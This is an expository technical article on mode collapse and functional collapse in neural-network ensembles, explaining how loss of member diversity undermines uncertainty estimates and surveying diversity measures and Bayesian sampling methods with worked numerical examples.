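# Mode collapse in sampled neural-network ensembles and its effect on uncertainty estimates

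## Why an ensemble's disagreement is read as uncertainty

An ensemble of neural networks is a group of trained networks, called members, that all receive the same input. Averaging the members' predictions tends to raise accuracy, and practitioners also use the differences between those predictions to judge uncertainty. They take a large difference as a warning that the ensemble's prediction is uncertain, and a small one as grounds for confidence. They get no warning when all the members make the same mistake, because the predictions then agree.

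Uncertainty about a prediction has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A digit scrawled so badly that it could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits a network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs has no basis for classifying a fox. Disagreement among an ensemble's members serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) caution that the line between the two is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and input features.

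### Averaging over the posterior

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them, and a finite training set seldom settles what they should be. Many settings fit the data about equally well and still differ on new inputs. Bayesian statistics deals with this by keeping all the settings and giving each a probability. A prior p(w) states how plausible a setting w is before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the probability that w assigns to the observed labels gives, up to a constant, the posterior, which is the probability distribution over weights given the training data D:

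p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

The prediction for a new input x is then an average over every setting, weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) contrast this average over the posterior with ordinary training, which in effect replaces the posterior with a single spike at one setting of the weights. They attribute many networks' overconfidence to this replacement. Keeping only one model discards the information that other, equally good models would have disagreed with it.

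Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so a plain mean over M settings approximates it. Those M settings are the ensemble, and they usually come from separate training runs, a sampling chain or repeated fine-tuning.

A deep ensemble consists of neural networks from separate training runs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default. They share an architecture and train on the whole training set, but each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different random order. The paper also reports that performance got worse when each network was trained on a different random resample of the data, a standard way of making the decision trees in an ensemble differ. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and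 neural networks generally do better with more data.

A sampling chain (Markov chain Monte Carlo) starts from one setting of the weights and takes many small steps, with noise scaled so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The ensemble's members are positions saved along the chain. Reaching those proportions can take a very large number of steps, and a chain of practical length may never leave the region where it began.

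Repeated fine-tuning creates each ensemble member by adapting the same pretrained network. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) uses LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank additions to them. These members take few resources to produce and share most of their weights.

Only the chain has a theorem guaranteeing that its members are eventually samples from the posterior. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) argues that although deep ensembles explore many solutions, this does not guarantee that they sample from the right distribution. Wilson and Izmailov think this matters less than it seems, because the aim is an accurate average prediction, and two parameter settings that compute nearly the same function are largely redundant for that purpose, however faithfully they were sampled. In their view, a few networks that compute different functions can approximate the integral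 better than many exact samples from one region.

### Modes and basins

The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss, so good networks lie in valleys. A valley, or connected region of low loss, is called a basin. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, the bottom of a basin is a peak of the posterior, called a mode. A deep ensemble starts five networks at random points and trains each one downhill. A short sampling chain moves a single network into one basin and records its weights as they vary near the bottom.

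Wilson and Izmailov also argue that the prediction for a given test input changes little within a basin but can change a lot between basins, so a second sample from the same basin adds little to the average. They tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem small enough that combining 200 long sampling chains gave a near-exact answer. A deep ensemble of 50 networks came close to that answer, including the wide uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior and here covered a single basin, gave very low uncertainty in the same gaps. Drawing more samples quickly brought the deep ensemble closer to the near-exact answer, while the variational result stayed about as far away.

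Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Networks sampled around a single training run could have very different weights and still make similar predictions, whereas networks from different random starts differed in both weights and predictions. Earlier work they review shows that the valleys in the loss landscape, which has millions of dimensions, are less separate than a drawing makes them look. A straight line between two independently trained networks crosses high loss, but curved paths of low loss connected every pair examined.

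### Splitting the entropy

Disagreement needs a number. The usual one starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p ln p, in units called nats. For two classes it runs from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 0.693, when both have probability 0.5. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures the ensemble's total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

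total entropy = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy of the members represents aleatoric uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one hypothesis (here, one set of weights) removes all doubt about which hypothesis is right, so the remaining entropy must come from noise as that hypothesis describes it. Because nobody knows which hypothesis is right, the entropy is averaged over members. The remainder, the mutual information, is how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member to trust. It is large when members disagree and zero when they agree, and new training data should shrink it by ruling some members out, as *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explains.

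Take three members and two classes, A and B.

| Members' probabilities for A | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The ensembles in the top two rows have the same averaged prediction and therefore the same total entropy. Their mutual information differs because the members of one predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while the members of the other all predict 0.5. The bottom row shows a weakness of the measure, since its mutual information is zero whether the input is an ordinary A or unlike anything in the training data. Mutual information is calculated only from the members' predictions, so an unfamiliar input raises it only if it makes those predictions differ.

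For regression, where each member predicts a mean and a variance, the uncertainty splits in the same way. The average of the members' variances represents the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means represents the epistemic part.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) examines how well an ensemble's disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty, without using a prior. Jain and Bates put random weights on the training examples, retrained, and computed the mutual information over many repetitions. They proved that, under standard conditions, including that the model family contains the truth, the result converges to its Bayesian counterpart as the data grow. Their estimate splits into variation from the data (what would change with a different training set) and variation from the training procedure (what changes with a different random seed). A deep ensemble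 trains every member on the same data, so it captures only the variation from seeds, and its members will not disagree if different seeds lead to the same function. In their experiments, seeds accounted for the larger share of the variation, which helps explain why deep ensembles work.

### Why more members may not help

Averaging reduces error because the members' mistakes partly cancel, and mistakes cancel only so far as they differ. Suppose that M members each predict a number, that each member's error has mean zero and variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the averaged error is the sum of all M² covariances divided by M². Of those terms, M are the members' own variances, s² each, and the other M(M − 1) are covariances between different members, ρs² each. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debate between AI agents, sets the steps out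 line by line. The result is

variance of the average = ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/M

Adding members shrinks the second term but does not change the first. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) notes that the variance of an investment portfolio has the same form, where buying more shares does not protect against a crash that hits all of them. Adding one member to an ensemble of M reduces the variance by (1 − ρ)s²/(M(M + 1)), which falls quickly as M grows, even when ρ is small. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of members, M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ), which is the number of fully independent members that would give the same variance.

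| ρ | M | Variance of the averaged error | Effective members | Expected variance among members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.28 s² | 3.6 | 0.9 s² |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.118 s² | 8.5 | 0.9 s² |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.92 s² | 1.09 | 0.1 s² |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.902 s² | 1.11 | 0.1 s² |

At ρ = 0.9, increasing the ensemble from 5 members to 50 takes ten times the computing but only reduces the variance from 0.92 s² to 0.902 s². At ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.28 s² with just 5 members.

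The last column matters more for uncertainty. Under the same assumptions, the variance a user should expect to see among the members is (1 − ρ)s², regardless of how many there are. With ρ = 0.9 and five members, the visible disagreement is 0.1 s², while the expected squared error of the averaged prediction is 0.92 s², about nine times as much. High correlation therefore keeps the error large while making the disagreement small. The gap can be even larger in practice, because the formula assumes errors that centre on zero. If all members are biased in the same direction, averaging preserves their shared bias in full and none of it appears as disagreement.

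Some false agreement is due to chance, and adding members should reduce it. Far from the training data, the members' predictions may be close to arbitrary, and a few can coincide. If five members each in effect tossed a coin between two classes, all five would agree one time in sixteen, while fifty members would almost never all agree. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, call it uncertainty collapse when an ensemble reports high confidence at a point with no training data nearby. They showed it on a wavy one-dimensional function with training points in only two regions. An ensemble of four small networks was too confident in parts of the regions without data, and so was an ensemble of 120. Chance can hardly explain agreement among 120 networks. Networks with the same design and training probably tend to extend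 a curve beyond the data in similar ways, which makes their errors correlated.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers score estimates indirectly. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

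ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.8 and 80% of them are right, while the other half have confidence 0.95 and 85% are right, the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Lower is better, but a low ECE alone proves little, because a forecaster who ignores the input and always predicts the overall class frequencies can also have an ECE near zero. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

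Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, summed or averaged over the test set, and again lower is better. It is a proper score, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and it rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence. The three members at 0.9 in the entropy example score 0.105 if the answer is A and 2.303 if it is B. The members at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, whose average is 0.5, score 0.693 either way. Disagreement therefore raises NLL when the confident ensemble would have been right, but lowers it by much more when that ensemble would have been wrong. NLL can also get worse during training while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues saw the test error of a 110-layer image classifier fall from 29% to 27% while its NLL rose.

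Both scores usually describe inputs like the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests measure whether the uncertainty score can identify inputs unlike the training data. A typical test trains on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixes in pictures of house numbers. The result is usually summarized by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It can be interpreted, as in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it would not change if a loss of diversity cut every input's mutual information to a tenth. However, an alarm with a fixed threshold would then miss most OOD inputs.

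### Mode collapse and functional collapse

An ensemble has undergone mode collapse when its samples all lie in one mode of a posterior that has several. It has undergone functional collapse when its members give nearly the same predictions, whether or not their weights are close. Either can occur without the other, but one often leads to the other, as the landscape picture suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg use this link to explain why variational methods, which tend to settle around a single mode, underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

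Members can share a basin and still differ in useful ways. Wilson and Izmailov argue that wide, flat basins contain a variety of good solutions. Their method based on this idea, MultiSWAG, draws 20 networks from the neighbourhood of each independently trained one. On artificially blurred photographs, it had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs, and the difference was clear when the blur was strong. Variety within basins can't explain all of the improvement, because a variant that kept only the centre of each neighbourhood also beat the deep ensemble.

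Functional collapse without mode collapse is harder to notice, because the usual precaution of training every member separately does not prevent it. The simplest example comes from symmetry, since renumbering a network's hidden units moves its weights to a distant point but leaves its function unchanged. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, points to a theory of extremely wide networks under which, in the limit and with suitable training, every random start leads to the same predictions. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, report that independently trained networks of ordinary size made overly similar predictions. Kirsch calls this effect epistemic uncertainty collapse, and Vieira and colleagues call it epistemic collapse. Separate training does not rule out mode collapse either, because different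 random starts may converge to the same mode, according to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025).

As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates and good ensemble members should increasingly agree, but agreement is harmful where the data do not justify it. Distinguishing justified from unjustified agreement requires test inputs on which the ensemble is wrong or should be uncertain.

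Several other phenomena have similar names. In a generative model, such as an image generator, mode collapse means that the outputs cover only a few of the kinds of example in the training data. Feature collapse occurs when a single network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal representation as familiar ones. In neural collapse, the last-layer features of each class in a single network tend to contract to a single point late in training. Mode collapse can also refer to a single language model repeating itself or giving nearly the same reply every time.

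## How diversity is measured in weights, features and predictions

Mode collapse concerns where the members' weights lie, and functional collapse concerns what the members predict, so they require different measurements. Researchers compare the members' weights, features (the intermediate numbers a network computes from an input) and predictions. The uncertainty estimate is calculated only from the predictions, but comparing weights and features can help explain why predictions agree, and may reveal differences that would affect predictions only on unfamiliar inputs.

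### Weights

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two members, each written as one long list of numbers. The simplest measures are

Euclidean distance = ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

cosine similarity = θ₁·θ₂ / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean, so the two measures are nearly equal when the weights average close to zero.

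These measures are good at detecting members that have barely moved apart. BatchEnsemble, for example, creates its members by rescaling the rows and columns of one shared weight matrix. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found cosine similarities close to 1 between members trained on handwritten digits, and those members almost always predicted the same labels.

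A low cosine similarity between two members' weights is much less informative than a high one. Fort and colleagues found that the weights of independently trained image classifiers were essentially orthogonal, but almost any two long random vectors are too. With a million random entries, the cosine similarity is within about 0.002 of zero 95% of the time. A high similarity can also mislead if the members are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network. If fine-tuning moves each copy by 1% of the length of the pretrained weight vector, in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity is 0.9999, however much the changes affect the predictions. Comparing only the changes from the pretrained weights avoids this problem.

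The loss barrier tests whether two networks share a basin. It mixes their weights in varying proportions and records how far the loss rises above what the two endpoints would suggest:

barrier = max over t from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − (1 − t)L(θ₁) − tL(θ₂) }

A barrier near zero means that loss stays low along the straight line between the networks. Networks that share a low-loss region can still make different predictions. Fort and colleagues review evidence that networks along the curved low-loss paths between independent solutions can compute very different functions.

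A large barrier does not guarantee different predictions either, because of permutation symmetry: the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons,

f(x) = v₁ r(w₁x) + v₂ r(w₂x), where r(z) = max(0, z)

and swap the neurons, so that each keeps its own incoming weight w and outgoing weight v.

| Network | w₁ | w₂ | v₁ | v₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
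| Original | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |
| Neurons swapped | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | x |
| Halfway between | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original and swapped weight vectors have a cosine similarity of −1 and a distance of 4, the largest possible for two vectors of norm 2. Yet the two networks give the same output for every input. If the correct output is x and the test inputs are 1 and −1, the mean squared error along the straight line between the two weight vectors is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, so an error barrier of 1 separates two networks that compute the same function.

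Networks with ReLU activations have a scaling symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. A penalty on large weights should in principle determine the scale, but *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) found that small networks trained with such a penalty never reached the scaling that minimized it.

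*Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) counts the weight settings that produce the same function in networks that use tanh. Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the output unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings and 2ⁿ choices of sign, which makes about 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ equivalent settings for 128 neurons. Under the usual priors they all have the same posterior probability, so the posterior repeats each mode that many times. An ensemble confined to one mode would therefore lose nothing if all the other modes were copies of it.

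### How many different functions remain

Wiese and colleagues asked how many sampling chains are needed to find every functionally distinct mode. They assumed three such modes, which a new chain reaches with probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. By their bound, 1,274 chains, with one sample from each, are enough to find all three with a probability of about 0.99. The bound is very conservative, since 56 chains would be enough under the same assumptions. Each chain misses the rarest mode with probability 0.92, and 0.92⁵⁶ is below 0.01.

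They then tried 1,274 chains on a small synthetic regression problem. The network had three hidden layers of 16 tanh neurons, and each function had about 2.58 × 10⁵⁴ equivalent parameter settings. As they added chains one at a time, the averaged prediction stabilized, and functional diversity had leveled off by the last chain. Sampling evidently did not need to cover all the equivalent settings. However, the researchers had assumed the three modes and their probabilities, and the networks were tiny. When they removed the symmetries from the posterior of a network with three hidden neurons, one distinct mode remained on one dataset and three on another.

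Laurent and colleagues looked for functional collapse in much larger networks. They calculated the mutual information between pairs of 1,000 independently trained ResNet-18 image classifiers, averaged over test images. Two networks that had learned the same function would score zero. When the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, the scores varied very little from pair to pair. The researchers concluded that the chance of training two similar networks was extremely low.

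A narrow range of scores rules out a few unusually similar pairs, but the range would also be narrow if all the pairs were equally too similar. Other results in the paper make that less likely. The mutual information of deep ensembles was more than three times as high on photographs of house numbers as on CIFAR-100, so their members disagreed more about unfamiliar images.

Results were less reassuring for a network with 392 parameters trained on handwritten digits, where a noticeable share of pairs had only about half the expected mutual information. Laurent and colleagues judged functional collapse likely in small networks. This is consistent with the few distinct modes that Wiese and colleagues found, since a small network has fewer ways to fit the data.

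Diversity on familiar test data is a poor guide to how much ensemble members will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. In the ResNet-18 experiment, a pair's mutual information on CIFAR-100 had no significant correlation with its mutual information on the house numbers. For networks trained on a different set of photographs and tested on images of textures, the correlation was only about 0.06.

### Features

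*ReBaPL* (Bendou, Ezzahir and colleagues, 2025) compares features instead of weights, partly because of permutation symmetry. It gives two networks the same batch of n images and treats each network's features as a cloud of n points, written u₁, …, uₙ for one network and u′₁, …, u′ₙ for the other.

The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to move one cloud onto the other. For clouds of equal size, it comes down to finding the best one-to-one pairing:

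W² = min over pairings of (1/n) Σ ‖uᵢ − u′ₚ₍ᵢ₎‖², where p(i) is the partner of i

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel κ, a similarity score that typically falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart:

MMD² = average κ(uᵢ, uⱼ) + average κ(u′ᵢ, u′ⱼ) − 2 × average κ(uᵢ, u′ⱼ)

It is large when points resemble others in their own cloud more than they resemble points in the other cloud.

Take a batch of two images and networks with a single feature each.

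| Network | Feature for the cat | Feature for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 5 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 5 |

Pairing the features of P and Q by image gives a mean squared distance of (25 + 9)/2 = 17. Pairing 0 with 1 and 4 with 5 gives the minimum, (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The distance between P and R is also 1. If all three networks classify an image as a dog when its feature exceeds 3, P agrees with R on both images and disagrees with Q on both. Neither the Wasserstein distance nor MMD can distinguish these cases, because neither depends on which image produced which point.

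The result also depends on the batch. The distance between P and Q would be 5 with only the cat and 3 with only the dog. Real features often have hundreds of dimensions, and a few dozen images give a noisy estimate of their distribution. Bendou and colleagues use batches of 32 or 64 during sampling. Their MMD estimate is biased upwards, especially in small batches, because its averages include each point's similarity to itself, although they call it unbiased.

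Rotating the features and the final layer's weights together can change the Wasserstein distance and MMD without changing any predictions. Suppose that an image has features (3, 0) and the final layer multiplies them by weights (1, 0), giving an output of 3. A quarter turn changes the features to (0, 3) and the weights to (0, 1). The output is still 3, although the features have moved by about 4.2. The same rotation preserves the output for every other image. Reordering the neurons of the layer being compared can have the same effect, so permutation symmetry can still affect feature comparisons. This is probably less of a concern for Bendou and colleagues, whose networks share a frozen pretrained model and have little freedom to rotate their features.

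Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes the effect of rotation. Put the features in matrices X and Y, with one row per image, and subtract each column's mean. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the images in one network with the pattern in the other. It is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's features has no effect. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, a low CKA indicates that two networks have learned qualitatively different representations even if they agree on the training data, and such networks may disagree on new inputs.

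A high CKA is harder to interpret. P and Q have a CKA of 1 because their features are mirror images apart from a shift, yet they disagree on both labels. Any two networks that distinguish the images have a CKA of 1 on a batch of two, so tiny batches can make networks look much more similar than they are.

*Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues, 2022) examines what the features represent, which these numbers do not measure. The researchers generated images that strongly activated parts of each sampled network, and trained a separate network to measure how similar the images were. In one example, only four of ten sampled networks recognized a photograph of a farm. The images generated from the other six contained shapes like farm animals, which were missing from the photograph. When the researchers pasted in a small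 sheep, all ten networks answered correctly. They also found that feature diversity correlated highly with uncertainty in the output. This approach can suggest why members disagree, but its distances depend on how the images are generated and on what the separate network has learned to treat as similar.

### Predictions

Measures based on predictions are unaffected by symmetries, since copies of a function always score zero. The most direct one is the label disagreement rate, the fraction of inputs on which two members predict different classes:

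disagreement = (1/N) × number of inputs where the predicted labels differ

The rate at which networks disagree on the predicted label changes only when a network's top label does. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) notes that this rate therefore underestimates how much the functions differ, although it does measure disagreement about decisions.

Other measures use the full probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is

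KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It depends on the order of p and q, so *LoMETab* (2026), a paper on ensembles for tabular data, averages both directions and then averages over all pairs of members and all test inputs. Mutual information also has a form based on KL divergence: it is the average divergence from each member's prediction to the averaged prediction. For M members it can't exceed ln M.

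These measures can rank the same pairs differently, as an example with two classes shows.

| Two members' probabilities for A | Same label? | Symmetric KL | Mutual information | Geometric spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | Yes | 0.269 | 0.063 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 and 0.9999 | Yes | 0.350 | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | No | 0.081 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The only pair of members that disagrees about the label scores lowest on every other measure. Symmetric KL is highest for the two members that are both confident in A, because one gives B a thousand times the probability that the other does. A few near-zero probabilities can therefore dominate an average of pairwise KL.

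Spread, which appears in the last column, connects disagreement to accuracy. It is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. For a numerical prediction with squared error, it equals the variance of the members' predictions around their mean. For classification it depends on how the predictions are pooled. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, distinguish arithmetic pooling, which averages the probabilities, from geometric pooling, which averages their logarithms and rescales the result to sum to 1:

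ln q_G(y) = (1/M) Σₘ ln qₘ(y) − ln Z

Here qₘ is member m's prediction, q_G is the pooled prediction and Z is the rescaling constant. If the true answer is y, the members' average loss is −(1/M) Σₘ ln qₘ(y) and the pooled loss is −ln q_G(y). Subtracting gives −ln Z, which is the same for every y. Averaging this difference over q_G then shows that

geometric spread = (1/M) Σₘ KL(q_G‖qₘ)

The geometric spread equals the mean KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the members, so it can be calculated without the true labels. The arithmetic spread depends on the label. If two members give answer A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the arithmetic spread is 0.020 when A is correct and 0.223 when B is correct, while the geometric spread is 0.067 in both cases.

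Spread measures how much pooling the members' predictions reduces their average loss, but not how wrong the pooled prediction still is. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start from the members' average loss and subtract the part that no model could avoid. They divide the rest into a visible part, the spread, and an invisible part, the avoidable loss that remains after pooling. Errors shared by all members belong to the invisible part.

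Ensemble size also affects measured diversity. The variance of M independent samples around their own mean is on average (M − 1)/M of the true variance, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply spread and mutual information by M/(M − 1) before comparing ensembles, which doubles the scores of a two-member ensemble. The correction is approximate because it assumes that members are independent and make similar predictions.

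The Vendi score, described by Gillis and Trappenberg, estimates how many different members an ensemble effectively has. It is computed by dividing a matrix of pairwise similarities between members by the number of members, M, and taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. Three identical members score 1, and three completely dissimilar ones score 3. If every pair among the three has a similarity of 0.9, the score is about 1.34. The score is only as meaningful as the similarity measure used.

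### Reading disagreement beside accuracy

Worse members usually disagree more. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time can differ in whether they are right on at most 10% of inputs. At 60% accuracy, the limit is 80%. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an exact identity for any pair:

1 − mean accuracy = share of inputs both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets wrong

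At a fixed accuracy, more disagreement of this kind means fewer shared mistakes, but if accuracy falls, disagreement can rise even if shared mistakes don't decrease.

Kim measured diversity in ensembles of three language models. One common measure, the share of questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong, added little information beyond the models' average error, with which it had a correlation of between 0.967 and 0.991 on three benchmarks. In every ensemble, some member could correct a mistake made by the strongest one, but a majority vote seldom did better than the strongest member alone. It did so in 9.95% of ensembles on the benchmark where voting worked best and 0.61% where it worked worst.

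Fort and colleagues adjust for accuracy by dividing the label disagreement rate by 1 − a, where a is the accuracy of the sampled network. A disagreement of 8% at 90% accuracy becomes 0.8, while 20% at 60% accuracy becomes 0.5, so the network with less raw disagreement ranks as more diverse. They also plot diversity against accuracy to show whether a method increases one while reducing the other.

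Squared error shows why maximizing diversity is a mistake. Suppose that the true value is 10.

| Two members' predictions | Average loss | Spread | Loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 and 14 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

An ensemble whose members differ more can still predict worse. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove that for many loss functions, if the members' predictions are pooled in a suitable way, the ensemble's expected loss equals the members' average bias plus their average variance minus diversity, leaving aside noise in the data. They conclude that diversity should be balanced against bias and variance. Making members more erratic increases diversity, but it also raises their variance, which can cancel the benefit.

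### Tracking diversity during training

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, propose a measure that compares the size of each average probability with the disagreement about it. For each class y, let μ(y) be the members' mean probability and σ(y) its standard deviation across members. The gate is

Γ(y) = 1 − exp(−μ(y) / (kσ(y)))

where the user sets k to control how strongly disagreement counts. Multiplying each member's probabilities by the gates, and rescaling them to sum to 1, reduces the weight of classes on which disagreement is large relative to the mean. If the members agree completely, σ is zero, the gates equal 1 and changing k has no effect. An ensemble whose results barely respond to k has therefore lost its diversity.

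A related score uses only the two most probable classes, i and j:

uncertainty = 1 − μ(i) × [1 − exp(−(μ(i) − μ(j)) / (σ(i) + σ(j)))]

Suppose there are two classes and three members, which give the first class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The mean is 0.7 and the score is about 0.58. If all three members give it 0.7, the score falls to 0.30. The averaged prediction is the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from disagreement between the members.

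Gillis and colleagues applied these measures to ensembles of 100 members that differed only in their last layer. They tracked diversity during training by plotting the plain variance of the members' probabilities, averaged over classes and images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the variance started high and eventually fell almost to zero, and by then changing k made no difference to the uncertainty estimates. This did not happen in every experiment, and some decline is expected as members learn to classify familiar images correctly.

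## Image classifiers sampled from a posterior

Much of the research on posterior sampling uses classifiers of small photographs. These networks have complicated loss landscapes, but it is still practical to train many of them and compare samples from one chain with networks trained from separate random starts. A single chain that explored the whole posterior could replace a deep ensemble. Whether a chain can explore that widely depends on how the sampler moves and on the loss landscape between the modes.

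### Langevin and Hamiltonian samplers

Let θ be the weights of a network, and define

U(θ) = −ln p(D | θ) − ln p(θ)

U(θ) is the training loss, summed over all examples, plus a penalty from the prior. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−U(θ)), so lowering U by 1 nat multiplies the density by about 2.7.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) turns gradient descent into a sampler by adding noise. It repeats these steps:

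1. Draw a random mini-batch of n examples from the N in the training set.
2. Estimate the gradient of U from the mini-batch, multiplying the data part by N/n so that it stands in for the whole training set.
3. Move the weights a small step downhill and add Gaussian noise.
4. After an initial period known as burn-in, save the weights at intervals as ensemble members.

In symbols, the move is

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − αₖ∇Ũ(θₖ₋₁) + √(2αₖ) εₖ

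where αₖ is the step size, Ũ is the mini-batch estimate of U, and εₖ is fresh standard Gaussian noise for every weight.

The factor √(2αₖ) gives the samples the right spread. For a single weight with U = θ²/2, the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1. With a constant step size α and an exact gradient, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − α and adds noise of variance 2α. The long-run variance v satisfies v = (1 − α)²v + 2α, so v = 1/(1 − α/2). This is about 1.05 for α = 0.1 and 1.005 for α = 0.01. Without the noise, the weight would shrink to zero, as in ordinary training.

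Smaller steps also reduce the error from mini-batches, so in theory the step size should decrease towards zero. However, *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that the step size controls both the downhill movement and the noise. A sampler with small steps is accurate but takes a very long time to move between modes.

Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds momentum. Each weight now has a velocity v as well as a position:

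θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + vₖ₋₁

vₖ = (1 − η)vₖ₋₁ − αₖ∇Ũ(θₖ) + √(2(η − γ̂)αₖ) εₖ

Here η is friction and γ̂ is an estimate of the noise that the mini-batches already supply. With η = 0.1, a weight keeps 90% of its velocity at each step, so pushes in a consistent direction accumulate. This helps the sampler move along a narrow valley instead of wandering back and forth.

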